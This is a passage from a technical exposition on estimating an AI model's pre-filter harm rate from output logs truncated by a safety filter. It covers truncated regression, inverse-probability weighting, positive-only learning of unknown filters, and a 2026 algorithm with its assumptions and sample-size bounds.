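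The error bound holds for any S*, but the proof that the algorithm runs in polynomial time requires S* to be a union of intervals with known endpoints, so that the computer can draw truncated scores directly. If the algorithm can only query S*, rejection sampling could take exponentially long in the worst case. *Truncated Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (2020), which covers data with more features than logged outputs, has the same limitation.

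*Oracle Efficient Truncated Statistics* (Karatapanis, Kontonis and Tzamos, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs fewer queries. Earlier algorithms for normal distributions and related families could try guesses under which the chance of passing was as low as about α^(log(1/α)), where α is the true pass rate. If α is 1%, that is one draw in 1.6 billion, ignoring constants. The new algorithm tries only guesses under which the chance is at least a constant multiple of α, or roughly one draw in 100.

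The method starts from the distribution that best fits the log under the assumption that there is no filter. It then searches only among distributions that fit almost as well under the same assumption, widening the search in steps until the truncated likelihood stops improving. The number of queries grows as a power of 1/α, whereas it previously grew faster than any power.

The theorem covers exponential families, which include the normal distributions, but not regression. It would apply separately to the two groups in the example, because each group's scores form a truncated normal distribution. The saving would be small there because half of the risky outputs pass, but it matters for filters that remove nearly everything.

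### From coefficients to a harm rate

The regression papers give only coefficients, but an evaluator needs a harm rate. With the correct w, the chance of harm is 2.3% for an ordinary request and 50% for a risky one. Averaging these over the 1,027 logged requests underestimates the rate, giving 4.6% instead of the true 6.6%, because half of the risky requests are missing from the log.

In Kouridakis and colleagues' formula, each kind of request's share of the log is its original share multiplied by its chance of passing the filter, then rescaled so that the shares add up to one. To reverse this, the evaluator gives each logged request a weight of 1/P(x), where P(x) is its chance of passing, calculated from the fitted w and the known filter. A request with a 50% chance of passing counts as two: itself and one that the filter removed.

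| | Ordinary | Risky | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in the log | 977 | 50 | 1,027 |
| Chance of passing | 97.7% | 50% | |
| Weight | 1.02 | 2 | |
| Requests after weighting | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Chance of harm | 2.3% | 50% | |
| Harmful outputs | 23 | 50 | 73 |

As a formula, with h(x) for the fitted chance that an output for request x is harmful,

r_pre ≈ Σ h(x)/P(x) ÷ Σ 1/P(x),

where both sums run over the logged requests. The second sum estimates how many outputs the model generated, so the evaluator also gets an estimate of the pass rate, 1,027 in 1,100 or 93%, without a count of the removed outputs.

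Statisticians have long used this kind of weighting to estimate the size of hidden populations. Böhning and van der Heijden (2009), in *A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches ...*, analyze a list of 3,346 methamphetamine users who contacted treatment institutions in Bangkok in 2001. They use the number of contacts per user to estimate each listed user's chance of making at least one. They then sum the inverses of these chances to estimate the whole population, including users who made no contact and so are not on the list.

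Their estimate also depends heavily on the model. If every user has the same average number of contacts and the counts follow a Poisson distribution (the standard model for counts of independent events), the estimate is 15,325 users. A method that relies less on that assumption, because it uses only the users with one or two contacts, gives 33,664. The two 95% confidence intervals are far apart.

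The harm rate in the example depends on its statistical model in the same way. No logged score is above 2, so all 73 harmful outputs in the estimate come from extending the bell curves past the cut-off. If the deployed model never produced a score above 2, and its scores below 2 had the same distribution as those in the log, the evaluator would see the same data but the true harm rate would be zero. Even with a known filter, only the assumption of normality rules this out.

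Even if the scores are normal, the small number of risky requests limits the precision of the estimate. Most of the harm comes from these requests, but they account for only 50 of the 1,027 outputs in the log. Moving the risky mean up or down by its standard error of 0.23 gives estimated harm rates from about 5.3% to 8.5%.

### Requests that almost never pass

Suppose users also send 100 extreme requests, with scores that average 5. The true harm rate is now 14.4%. An output for an extreme request has a 0.13% chance of passing, so 87% of the time none of these outputs reaches the log. The evaluator then has no extreme outputs to weight, and the estimate stays at 6.6%. If one gets through, its weight is 741, and the estimate jumps to 44%. Averaged over many logs, the estimated number of extreme requests is correct, but no single log gives an estimate near the true rate.

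This assumes that the evaluator knows the exact chance of passing. In practice the evaluator estimates it from the fitted coefficients, and small errors in them have large effects on the weights. If the fitted mean for extreme requests were 5.3 instead of 5, the weight would be about 2,070. At 4.7 it would be about 290.

Ma and Wang (2018), in *Robust Inference Using Inverse Probability Weighting*, show that weighted averages in general have infinite variance if small chances are common enough. Their errors then no longer follow a bell curve, and the usual confidence intervals are wrong even in very large samples. These problems begin roughly when the chances of passing are spread evenly near zero. If more of them than that are close to zero, the estimate also converges more slowly. In one such case (a tail index of 1.5), halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. The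 standard bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also fails here.

Analysts often respond by dropping cases with very small chances of passing. This makes the estimate more stable but biases it by an amount that depends on how many such cases there are. The bias is especially serious for a safety filter, because the requests least likely to pass are the ones most likely to lead to harm. Dropping every request with less than a 1% chance of passing would bring the estimate back to 6.6% in every log, which is less than half the true rate.

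Ma and Wang propose a correction for this bias and confidence intervals based on repeatedly analysing smaller subsamples. But in the usual applications, the analyst also has the background variables of the missing cases and can use them to estimate each case's chance of being observed. Under truncation, those variables are missing too. *Heavy Tail Robust Estimation and Inference for Average Treatment Effects* (Chaudhuri and Hill, 2024) trims cases whose weighted outcome is extreme, whatever their chance of passing. I doubt this would make much difference for a log, because a request that almost never passes is usually also almost certain to be harmful, so it would be dropped whether cases were trimmed by weighted outcome or by chance of passing.

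The evaluator doesn't need weights if the log keeps the requests whose outputs the filter removed, as many API logs do. They can instead average the fitted chance of harm over all 1,200 requests, including the 100 extreme ones. Even if the filter removed all 100 extreme outputs, the log would record those removals, which are strong evidence that such outputs usually score well above the cut-off.

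## Learning an unknown filter from the outputs that passed

The corrections in the previous section all used S*, the set of scores that the filter lets through. An evaluator who doesn't know the filter's rule must first estimate S* from a log that contains only scores inside it. Computer scientists call this *positive-only learning*. A "positive" is any output that passed the filter, harmful or not, and a "negative" is any output that the filter blocked.

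Leslie Valiant raised the problem of learning from positive examples alone in 1984, when he introduced the standard mathematical model of learning from examples (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, 2026). He thought it reasonable to discuss how the attributes of elephants are distributed, but preferred not to do the same for non-elephants. Medical records similarly list people diagnosed with a disease but seldom certify that someone doesn't have it.

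In the formal version, D* is the distribution of all scores before filtering. The learner receives n independent draws from D* that landed in S*, along with a class of sets that includes S*, such as the intervals. With probability at least 1−δ, it must return a set that disagrees with S* on at most a share ε of the outputs from D*. Blocked outputs count toward this error, so the answer "everything passes" is wrong about every output the filter removed, even though it fits any log perfectly. The necessary n can depend on ε, δ and the class but not on D*, so an evaluator can determine in advance how large a log is enough.

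### One interval is easy and two are impossible

If S* is a single interval, the evaluator can estimate it as the range from the lowest logged score to the highest. Every score in that range passes the filter, so the estimate never accepts a blocked output. It can only err by rejecting passing outputs that score outside the range. On average, these make up at most 2/(n+1) of passing outputs, because a new passing output is equally likely to take any of the n+1 ranks and falls outside the range only if it ranks first or last. With 999 logged outputs, this bound is 0.2% for any D*.

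The argument fails if S* can be two intervals with a blocked gap between them. Every log has empty stretches between neighbouring scores. The filter may have removed the outputs there, or such outputs may be so rare that none occurred.

Suppose there are two million possible scores. Half of the model's outputs are spread evenly over one million of them, chosen at random. The other half all have one further score, g, and the filter blocks only g. S* then consists of two intervals, the scores below g and the scores above it. A log of 1,000 outputs contains at most 1,000 different scores, and nothing in it indicates which of the others is g. If the evaluator's estimate accepts a share a of the unseen scores, it accepts g with probability a, and accepting g misclassifies half of all outputs. The estimate also wrongly rejects a share of about 1−a of the other half. The expected error is a/2 +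 (1−a)/2, or about 50%, whatever the value of a. A larger log would reduce the error here, but the same construction with more scores would bring it back to about 50%.

*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) uses a similar half-and-half construction to prove a general version of this result. For any learner and any finite log, there is a case where the learner's error exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time, even though half of all outputs pass. Knowing a minimum pass rate therefore doesn't help here, although it narrowed the bounds on the harm rate earlier.

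The theorem rules out a guarantee for a log of any stated size. If a stretch stays empty as the log grows without limit, with the model and filter fixed, then either the filter blocks it or the model never produces outputs there, so the evaluator makes no error by rejecting it. But nobody can tell from the log when it is large enough.

### Which filters can be learned without help

In 1987, Balas Natarajan asked what a learner can do if it must never accept a blocked output. The only safe answer is the intersection of all the sets in the class that contain the whole log. Natarajan also required the answer to belong to the class, and showed that learning is then possible only if these intersections are in the class. Haim Shvaytser and Jyrki Kivinen later studied learners whose answer can lie outside the class.

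If some wrong acceptances are tolerable and the answer can take any form, the condition is that the finite intersections of sets in the class have a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension, a measure of a class's complexity, is the largest number of points that its sets can split in every possible way. Intervals meet the condition because their intersections are also intervals, which have a VC dimension of 2. Sets with one gap each fail it because their intersections can have any number of gaps, which gives the intersections an infinite VC dimension.

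*What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (2026) describes the 1-centered star number, a related quantity that is easier to check. It is the largest number of points that can be chosen so that, for each one, some set in the class leaves it out and keeps all the others. For intervals it is 2, because no interval can leave out a middle point while keeping the points on both sides. For pairs of intervals it has no limit.

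For a filter that uses two scores, say one for violence and one for sexual content, the test's result depends on how the filter combines them. If each score has its own cut-off, the star number is 2, since the filter can block one point and pass the others only if that point has the highest value on one of the scores. An evaluator can then learn the filter by using the highest logged value of each score as its cut-off. If the filter blocks outputs when a weighted sum of the scores is too high, with unknown weights, its boundary is a sloping line. A line can separate any one point on a circle from the others, however many there are, so the star number is infinite and the evaluator can't learn the filter from the log alone.

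Much of the recent theory concerns the narrower question of when the learner can choose its answer from the assumed class of filters. Natarajan conjectured that his condition was still necessary even if the learner could wrongly accept some blocked outputs, and Ben-David and colleagues disproved this. For example, the class might contain only filters that pass category 1 alone, category 2 alone, or both and exactly one other. If a log contains many 1s and 2s and nothing else, the safe answer is "1 and 2", but no filter in the class passes exactly those two categories. The learner can add a third category chosen at random from a long list. The guess will probably be wrong, but it is unlikely to be a category that makes up much of what the filter blocked.

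*Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (Ben-David, Mansouri and Mehrotra, 2026) shows that, for one class of sets, the standard axioms of mathematics can't settle whether a learner that sees only positive examples and must return a set from the class can succeed without random choices. An evaluator can ignore this question, because correcting a harm rate requires a set close to S*, which needn't have the same form as S*.

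### What a reference distribution adds

Draws from D* would show whether the filter blocks a region with no logged outputs or outputs there are just rare. If many draws fell in such a region, the filter must have removed outputs there. Learning with such draws is called learning from positive and unlabeled examples, because the draws aren't labeled as passing or blocked. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, prove lower bounds on how many examples this takes, and for some classes no number of positive examples can replace the unlabeled ones.

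But an evaluator with a sample of unfiltered outputs could grade it directly and wouldn't need the log. An evaluator without one needs to know whether a worse sample will do, such as one from an earlier version of the model, from test prompts run without the filter, or, as Kouridakis and colleagues propose, from a first regression fit. The distribution D of such a sample is the *reference distribution*. In an example from genetics by Lee and colleagues, the positives are genes that laboratories have confirmed as causes of disease, and the reference is all known genes, many of which nobody would have considered testing.

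They require D* to be *smooth* with respect to D. For constants s between 0 and 1 and q of at least 1, every region S must satisfy

D*(S) ≤ (1/s)·D(S)^(1/q).

The condition means that a region that rarely receives reference draws can't contain many of the unfiltered outputs. Equivalently, D(S) must be at least (s·D*(S))^q. With s = 1/2 and q = 1, a region with 10% of the unfiltered outputs must receive at least 5% of the reference draws.

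The condition allows some reference draws to fall on scores that the model never produces, but it requires the reference to cover the scores that the model often produces. For example, if half the reference comes from D* and the other half from an unrelated distribution, then D(S) is at least half of D*(S) for every region S, so the condition holds with s = 1/2 and q = 1.

The exponent q allows for references whose tails are too thin. Suppose the true scores are normal with mean 1, the reference is normal with mean 0, and both have standard deviation 1. At a score of x, the true density is e^(x−0.5) times the reference density. This ratio has no upper limit, so no value of s works with q = 1. With q = 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives D*(S) ≤ e^0.5·D(S)^0.5, so s is about 0.61.

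With a smooth reference, the evaluator can reject a stretch with no logged outputs if it has many reference draws. Either the filter blocks that stretch or the model rarely produces outputs there, so rejecting it adds little error. If the stretch has few reference draws, the evaluator can accept it, also with little error, because smoothness guarantees that few unfiltered outputs lie there.

### Why minimising errors fails, and what works instead

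One method is to label the logged outputs "passed" and the reference draws "blocked", then choose the set that makes the fewest mistakes. This works if D equals D*, but can fail badly otherwise. In the previous section's example, with 1,000 ordinary requests, 100 risky ones and a cut-off at 2, about 17% of the logged scores lie between 1 and 2. Suppose 60% of the reference draws fall there, perhaps because the reference came from riskier prompts. Moving the estimated cut-off from 2 to 1 wrongly rejects 17% of the log but avoids accepting 60% of the reference, so this lowers the total error rate. The estimated filter would then block outputs known to have passed, and more data wouldn't change that.

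Lee and colleagues therefore require the chosen set to contain every logged output. Among the sets in the class that do, the learner picks the one that contains the fewest reference draws. They call this *pessimistic* because it rejects as many reference draws as it can.

One round isn't enough. If the class is pairs of intervals, the learner can reject only one gap at a time, and the gap with the most reference draws may be one where the model never produces outputs. The gap that the filter actually blocks would then remain in the estimate. So the learner discards the reference draws already rejected, solves the problem again with the rest, and repeats this (εs)^(−q) times. The final estimate is the intersection of all the sets found, so an output passes only if every round accepted it.

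The number of rounds, T, comes from a counting argument. No round rejects more reference draws than the one before, since otherwise the learner would have chosen the later set in the earlier round. No two rounds reject the same draw, so the last round rejects at most a share 1/T = (εs)^q of the draws. The true S* contains the whole log, so the learner could have chosen it in that round, and it can't have rejected more draws than the set the learner chose. The part of the final estimate outside S* therefore contains at most a share (εs)^q of the reference. By the smoothness condition, it contains at most (1/s)·((εs)^q)^(1/q) = ε of the unfiltered outputs.

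The opposite mistake, rejecting outputs that would pass, stays small because every round accepts the whole log. If the log is large enough, each round rejects at most about (εs)^(2q) of the outputs that would pass, and all the rounds together reject at most about (εs)^q.

The log and the reference sample must each have a size of about (εs)^(−2q) times the VC dimension plus log(1/δ), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The required size depends far more on the quality of the reference than on the complexity of the filter, as these figures for an error of 5% show.

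| Reference | s | q | Rounds | Multiplier for the sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical to D* | 1 | 1 | 20 | 400 |
| Half from D*, half irrelevant | 0.5 | 1 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Normal, with the mean off by one standard deviation | 0.61 | 2 | about 1,090 | about 1.2 million |

These sample sizes are provably sufficient, but a smaller sample may well be enough in a given case. When q = 1 and the reference also never over-represents a region by more than a constant factor, Lee and colleagues reduce the dependence on ε from 1/ε² to 1/ε. An evaluator who has several candidate references but doesn't know which is good can pool them. When q = 1, pooling four references in equal shares divides s by at most four, which multiplies the required sample by at most 16.

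### A correct filter can still leave the harm rate open

An example from Lee and colleagues shows that the learner's answer sometimes has to lie outside the class, and also how little learning S* may improve an estimate of the harm rate. In one world, the model's scores are spread evenly from −2 to 1 and the filter drops everything below −1. In the other, the scores are spread evenly from −1 to 2 and the filter drops everything above 1. The logged scores are spread evenly from −1 to 1 in both worlds. A reference spread evenly from −2 to 2 satisfies the smoothness condition in both, with s = 3/4 and q = 1.

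Each filter has a single cut-off, but no single cut-off is right in both worlds. Passing only scores from −1 to 1 is right in both, because the only scores this rule wrongly rejects are ones the model never produces. If outputs that score above 1.5 are harmful, the pre-filter harm rate is zero in the first world and one in six in the second, even though the evaluator has the same log, the same reference and a perfect estimate of the filter in each.

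This ambiguity arises because smoothness allows the reference to produce outputs that the model doesn't. If a region contains many reference draws but no logged outputs, the filter may have blocked it or the model may not produce outputs there, and the learning guarantee doesn't distinguish the two cases. The estimate of S* replaces only knowledge of the filter, so the evaluator still needs a model of the unfiltered scores, such as the normal regression in the previous section, to get a harm rate.

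### Finding the intervals

For many classes, finding the best set in each round is very slow. Kouridakis and colleagues show that it is easy when S* is a union of at most k intervals on a line. Any such set that contains the whole log can leave out at most k−1 of the gaps between neighbouring logged scores, so the best choice in each round is the k−1 gaps with the most remaining reference draws. Over (εs)^(−q) rounds, this amounts to rejecting the fullest gaps until there are (k−1)/(εs)^q of them. The rounds therefore collapse into a single sort:

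1. Sort the n logged scores from lowest to highest.
2. Take n reference draws and count how many fall in each of the n−1 gaps between neighbouring logged scores.
3. Reject the (k−1)/(εs)^q gaps with the highest counts.
4. Accept everything else between the lowest and the highest logged score.

The running time is proportional to n·log n, so the algorithm can handle a log with millions of outputs. With k = 2, ε = 0.2 and a perfect reference, it rejects five gaps, although the filter has at most one between its two intervals. The estimate can therefore have up to six intervals. The extra rejections protect against a reference that puts more draws in a gap the filter allows than in the one it blocks. They add little error when the log is large, because a gap between two neighbouring scores then rarely contains many of the outputs that would pass.

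### A single cut-off at 2

In the 1,100-request example, suppose that the evaluator no longer knows the cut-off and assumes only that S* is one interval.

With k = 1, there are no gaps to reject, so the algorithm doesn't use the reference and estimates the cut-off as the highest logged score. Near a score of 2, the model generates about 94 outputs per unit of score (54 ordinary and 40 risky). The highest logged score is therefore about 1/94, or 0.01, below the true cut-off on average, and within about 0.03 of it in 95% of logs.

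The estimate is less precise where outputs are sparse, but the cut-off also matters less there. With a cut-off at 4, the typical error would be about 0.18, and the filter would remove only two or three of the 1,100 outputs.

The method depends heavily on the assumption that no logged output lies outside S*. If a grader mistakenly gives one logged output a score of 3.5, the estimated cut-off moves from 2 to 3.5.

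### A filter that hides only scores from 2 to 3

Now suppose the filter removes only outputs with scores between 2 and 3. This could happen if a classifier blocks everything above 2 but a retention rule keeps the most severe outputs for investigators. The log has about 1,044 outputs. About 17 of them score above 3, so the logged harm rate is 1.6%, while the true rate is still 6.6%.

An evaluator who assumed a single interval would take the highest logged score, typically around 4.5, as the cut-off and conclude that almost nothing was missing. Allowing for two intervals requires the reference. To build the best possible reference, a computer uses the true regression coefficients to draw one score for each logged request from the unfiltered normal distribution, which has mean 0 for an ordinary request and 2 for a risky one.

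About 43 of these 1,044 draws land between 2 and 3, 21 from ordinary requests and 22 from risky ones. The log has no outputs there, so all of them fall in a single gap between consecutive log scores. Elsewhere the log and the reference are about equally dense, so the next score up the scale is about equally likely to come from either. About half of the gaps there therefore contain no reference draws, a quarter contain one, and so on. Among roughly a thousand such gaps, the fullest should contain about ten draws. A gap with 43 is far outside what chance would produce, which is the evidence that the filter removed something.

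With ε at 10% and a perfect reference, the algorithm rejects the blocked gap and nine ordinary gaps with roughly seven to ten draws each. The evaluator therefore wrongly treats about 4% of unfiltered outputs as blocked, which is within the permitted error. Someone who trusted the reference would reject only the gap that stands out and avoid most of this error.

The filter removed about 56 outputs. The 43 draws don't estimate that number, because the reference uses only the requests still in the log, and about a third of the risky ones are gone. Weighting each logged request by the inverse of its chance of passing, as in the previous section, raises the figure from 43 to about 56.

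In practice the evaluator doesn't know the true coefficients, but the gap is wide enough to show up even with poor estimates of them. Ordinary least squares, which ignores the filter, would estimate the mean of the risky scores at about 1.76 instead of 2. A reference built from that fit would still have about 38 draws in the gap.

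## Estimating the regression when the filter is unknown

An evaluator who has only the log knows neither S* nor the regression coefficients w. They could estimate w if they knew S*, or simulate a reference distribution and learn S* if they knew w. Three algorithms, from 2019, 2024 and 2026, recover both from the log. They differ mainly in how much data and computing time they need.

This is possible because a filter made of a few intervals doesn't distort the bell curve where it lets outputs through. In the 1,100-request example with the filter that hides only scores from 2 to 3, a request with mean score μ produces scores near 1 e^(μ−0.5) times as often as scores near 0. This ratio is 0.6 for ordinary requests and 4.5 for risky ones. Any filter that passes both scores leaves these ratios unchanged, so the evaluator can work out the means without knowing what happens above 2. This approach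 fails for the filters in the two-worlds example because each of them thinned out the outputs over a whole range of scores, which changed the ratios.

### Trying every bell curve

Shah and Jaiswal proved in 1966 that, for one normal variable truncated to an unknown interval, an analyst can estimate the distribution from the moments of the truncated data (the average, the average square and so on). *Estimation of Parameters of the Truncated Normal Distribution with Unknown Bounds* (2026) gives newer estimators for the mean, the standard deviation and both cut-offs.

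*Efficient Truncated Statistics with Unknown Truncation* (Kontonis, Tzamos and Zampetakis, 2019) allows any number of dimensions d and any class of regions with a finite VC dimension. Its method tries a fine grid of guesses for the mean and covariance of the unfiltered distribution. For each guess, it considers the regions in the class that contain every logged point and picks the one with the smallest probability under that guess. This is the maximum-likelihood choice, because the density of each logged point is divided by the probability of the region. The method then compares the results in a tournament to find the one that best matches the log.

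The tournament can reach an error of ε with about VC/ε + d²/ε² logged points, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The second term is the number of points the task would require with no filter. For ten dimensions and an error of 0.1, that term is 10,000, and not knowing the filter adds only 10 points for each unit of VC dimension.

The obstacle to this approach is computing time. Kouridakis and colleagues give its running time for regression, with d normally distributed features, k intervals and an error of ε, as about k·(d/ε)^d steps. With ten features and an error of 0.1, that is 10^20 steps for each interval, or about 3,000 years at a billion steps per second.

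An evaluator whose only feature is the category of the request doesn't need a faster algorithm. The scores within one category form a one-dimensional normal distribution, so the search covers only a mean and a standard deviation. A grid with 100 values of each has 10,000 guesses. The 2019 theorem then applies to each category separately, provided that enough of that category's outputs reached the log. Faster algorithms matter when the regression has many features.

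### Learning the region first

Kontonis and colleagues considered the more direct plan of learning the region and then running the known-filter algorithm on it. They rejected it because it would need more data than the tournament, and because they saw no way to guarantee that a region learned from passing outputs alone would be close to the true one. Both later algorithms follow this plan and use a reference distribution to get that guarantee.

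Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis took the first step in 2024, in *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians*. They treat a request's features and its score as a single point (x, y). If the features are normally distributed, so are these points, and the coefficients w appear in the covariance between x and y. Kontonis and colleagues had found a faster method than the tournament in 2019, but it worked only for uncorrelated variables, so it can't be used for regression. The 2024 algorithm is also faster than the tournament, and it handles any covariance.

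The paper describes the unknown region with a polynomial whose degree rises as the permitted error falls. In ten variables, a polynomial of degree 10 has about 185,000 coefficients, and one of degree 20 has about 30 million. The running time and the required log size both grow as d^poly(k/ε). For general regions in many dimensions, no algorithm in a broad class can avoid this kind of growth. The paper also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for regions with a single flat boundary. A single cut-off on the score defines such a region, so it should be one of the easy cases when the features are normally distributed.

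Features in real logs are rarely normally distributed. In the running example, the only feature that varies is 0 for an ordinary request and 1 for a risky one. The 2026 algorithm by Kouridakis and colleagues, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, requires only *sub-Gaussian* features, meaning that extreme values are at least as rare as in some normal distribution. Any feature with a fixed range qualifies. The filter in their setting acts on the score alone, so the region is a set of intervals on a line and the algorithm avoids the polynomials.

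### The 2026 algorithm

The algorithm has five steps, and the proof uses fresh logged outputs at each stage.

1. Fit ordinary least squares to the log as if there were no filter. Call the result ŵ.
2. For each logged request x, draw a simulated score from the normal distribution with mean ŵ·x and standard deviation 1, without filtering it.
3. Use the simulated scores as the reference distribution and learn the region by rejecting the fullest gaps between logged scores. Also reject any score beyond a large limit. Call the result S.
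4. Starting from ŵ, run the gradient steps of the known-filter method with S in place of S*. Whenever a step leaves a fixed ball around ŵ, move back to the nearest point inside it.
5. Repeat step 4 several times and return a result that lies close to at least three-fifths of the others.

Least squares is biased here, but the bias is bounded. If a request has a chance a of passing, the filter shifts its average score by at most √(2·ln(1/a)) + 1. This limit is 2.2 when a is 50% and 4.0 when a is 1%. Scores can shift more for requests with a very small chance of passing, but few of these requests reach the log, so they have little effect on the fit.

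In the example, least squares estimates a mean of −0.05 for ordinary requests and 1.76 for risky ones, so ŵ is 0.20 from the true coefficients. The paper's general bound on this distance, for unlimited data, is 27, and the ball has a radius of 108. The bound is loose mainly because it grows quickly when one kind of request is scarce, and only 6% of the logged requests are risky.

A rough initial estimate ŵ is good enough to build the reference because the smoothness condition still holds when the bell curve is shifted. Kouridakis and colleagues prove that the simulated scores satisfy the condition with a constant s and an exponent q that grows with the square of the distance between ŵ and w. The proof requires sub-Gaussian features because an error in the coefficients shifts a request's simulated scores in proportion to its features. If a log had many extreme requests, its simulated scores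 would be far from the real ones. The 2024 algorithm built its reference from the formula for a normal distribution, so it couldn't handle features with other distributions.

The ball keeps the search where the objective is steep enough. Far from w, the objective can be almost flat, so coefficients could give a nearly optimal value even if they were wrong. A ball is simpler to work with than the known-filter algorithm's allowed region, but it makes some constants in the proof exponentially worse.

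### What goes wrong when the region is slightly wrong

Suppose an evaluator reads in the documentation that a classifier blocks every output scoring above 2, but doesn't know that a retention rule keeps those scoring above 3. About 17 logged outputs score above 3. Under the evaluator's assumed region, these outputs have zero density whatever the coefficients w. The likelihood of the whole log is then zero for every w, so the evaluator can't estimate w by maximising it.

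The gradient formula from the known-filter method still gives finite numbers, because it compares only the logged scores with the predicted averages, but following it here is worse than making no correction. The logged risky scores average 1.76. For scores cut off at 2 to average that much, most of the bell curve must lie above 2, so the method estimates the risky mean as 5.7.

A learned region can cause the same problem on a smaller scale. With the settings in the previous section, the interval method rejected nine ordinary gaps containing about 4% of the unfiltered outputs. In a fresh log of 1,000 outputs, about 40 would fall in those gaps, and any one of them would make the likelihood zero.

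Kouridakis and colleagues use a modified likelihood from the 2024 paper. With φ for the normal density, it is

L_S(w) = −E_x E_y [log φ(y − w·x) − log P_S(w, x)],

where x is a logged request and P_S(w, x) is the chance that a score with mean w·x falls in S. The change is in the average over y, which covers only scores that lie in both S and S*. None of these is impossible under S, so the logarithm is always finite. If S equals S*, this is the usual likelihood with its sign reversed, so the algorithm minimises it.

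In the example, the evaluator ignores the 17 outputs that score above 3. The remaining risky scores average 1.20, which the known-filter method again corrects to 2. The estimate is correct even though the evaluator is wrong about the filter.

This works whenever S lies inside S*. Ignoring the logged outputs outside S leaves exactly the log that a stricter filter would have produced, and the evaluator knows the stricter filter's rule. The harm-rate weights also work if the evaluator computes them from S and applies them to the remaining outputs. Dropping outputs makes the estimate less precise. The standard error of the risky mean is 0.23 without the outputs above 3, but would be about 0.11 with the true region.

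An evaluator can use this without running the 2026 algorithm by finding a range of scores that the filter definitely leaves alone, discarding everything outside it, and applying the known-filter method to the rest. A narrower range leaves less information and makes the answer depend more on the bell curve having exactly the assumed shape.

Only blocked scores that S wrongly accepts can move the minimum of L_S away from the true coefficients. The interval method limits this error well because it accepts a blocked stretch only if few simulated scores fell there, which usually means the filter removed few outputs there. In the example, the method rejects the gap from 2 to 3, so S is inside S*.

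In general, if S misclassifies a share ε of unfiltered scores, the minimizer of L_S inside the ball is at most √d·ε^(1/6) from w, up to a constant factor. The algorithm adds another error because its steps use every logged output, including those outside S. Discarding those outputs would change the mix of requests over which L_S is averaged, but keeping them makes the gradient wrong by up to about √d·ε^(1/4). Both errors vanish as ε goes to zero, but because the exponents are small, ε has to be tiny for the errors to be small.

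### What the log has to satisfy

The theorem assumes that logged outputs are independent draws from the regression model. It also makes several other assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check more fully than others.

| Assumption, in terms of a log | Is it necessary? | Can the evaluator check it? |
|---|---|---|
| The pass rate is at least a known value α | Some positive minimum is provably necessary | Not from the log; the operator has to vouch for it |
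| The logged requests vary enough in every direction | Provably necessary | Yes, from the logged requests |
| The filter passes at most k intervals of scores, with k known | Some limit on complexity is necessary, but it needn't be this one | Only in part, by looking for gaps |
| Extreme feature values are rare, and the coefficients have at most a known size R | Not shown to be necessary | In part, from the logged features |
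| Scores depend linearly on the features, with normal noise of variance 1 | Part of the model | Only where the filter passes outputs |
| The filter acts on the score alone | Part of the model | Only with information about the filter |

Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2018 that a minimum pass rate is necessary. As the pass rate approaches zero, the number of logged outputs needed grows without limit.

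Kouridakis and colleagues prove that variation among the logged requests is necessary, using an example that applies directly to a log. Suppose requests come in ten equally common kinds and the filter passes outputs that score between −1 and 1. Outputs for nine kinds have a mean score of 0, and outputs for the tenth have a mean of either 5 or −5. In both cases about 61% of all outputs pass, so the overall pass rate is high enough. But an output for the tenth kind passes only about 3 times in 100,000, so only about one in 190,000 logged outputs is of that kind. A log of 10,000 outputs has only a 5% chance of containing any.

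The evaluator therefore can't tell whether the tenth mean is 5 or −5. If scores above 2 are harmful, the pre-filter harm rate is 12% in the first case and 2% in the second. All ten kinds were equally common among the original requests, so it was the filter that removed the variation the evaluator needed. The evaluator can at least detect this problem if the log has a feature for the tenth kind, because that feature will be almost constant.

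The assumption about extreme features is weaker than in earlier work on known filters, which required features to lie in a fixed range. It could still fail for prompt length, for example, because a few very long prompts might dominate the fit. Capping the length or taking its logarithm would help, but the score must then depend linearly on the transformed length.

The noise assumption is harder to relax. In a real log, the standard deviation of the noise is unknown, so the evaluator would have to estimate it along with everything else. Daskalakis, Stefanou and colleagues estimated it for a known filter in 2021, but the 2026 theorem fixes the variance at 1.

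The final assumption allows a common arrangement in which a system blocks some requests outright and then filters the remaining outputs by score. Blocking only changes which requests reach the model, and the theorem allows any sub-Gaussian mix of requests, so the coefficients are still correct. The harm rate then describes only the requests that were not blocked. A filter that applies a stricter cut-off to some requests than to others breaks the assumption. The 2024 algorithm allows that kind of dependence, but only for normally distributed features.

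### The size of the log that the proof requires

To estimate the coefficients to within ζ, the algorithm sets the permitted region error ε to about ζ^8/(d³·R^6), then shrinks it by a factor that depends on the other constants. For ζ = 0.1, d = 10 and R = 1, ε is about 10^−11 before that last factor, so the evaluator could misclassify at most about one in a hundred billion unfiltered scores.

The eighth power comes from errors in the gradient, which can leave the objective about √d·ε^(1/4) above its minimum. Near the minimum, the objective rises with the square of the distance, so the coefficients can be off by the square root of that amount, which is proportional to ε^(1/8). Keeping the error in the coefficients to ζ therefore requires an ε proportional to ζ^8.

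The previous section bounded the number of outputs needed to learn a region at about (εs)^(−2q). Even with a perfect reference, where s and q are both 1, a region error of 10^−11 would take 10^22 logged outputs. With a known filter, the corresponding number is d/ζ², or 1,000. Halving the coefficient error takes four times as much data with a known filter, but 2^16 (about 65,000) times as much under the bound for an unknown filter.

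Kouridakis and colleagues give the full bound as

n = k·(d/ζ)^E, where E is about (σ + β)^6/(ρ^4·α²).

σ measures how widely the features spread, β is a bound on the length of their average, and ρ² is the least variation among logged requests in any direction. The formula for E omits constants and logarithmic factors. The number of intervals only multiplies the total, so the total is only a little larger for a complicated filter than for a simple one. The pass rate and the variation among requests matter much more because they are in the exponent. Halving either α or ρ² quadruples E.

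With these quantities fixed, n is polynomial in d and 1/ζ, so computer scientists would call the algorithm efficient. The polynomial can still be enormous. In the running example, E is about 20,000 if the hidden constant is 1, even though the regression has only two coefficients and the blocked gap is already clear in the log of 1,044 outputs.

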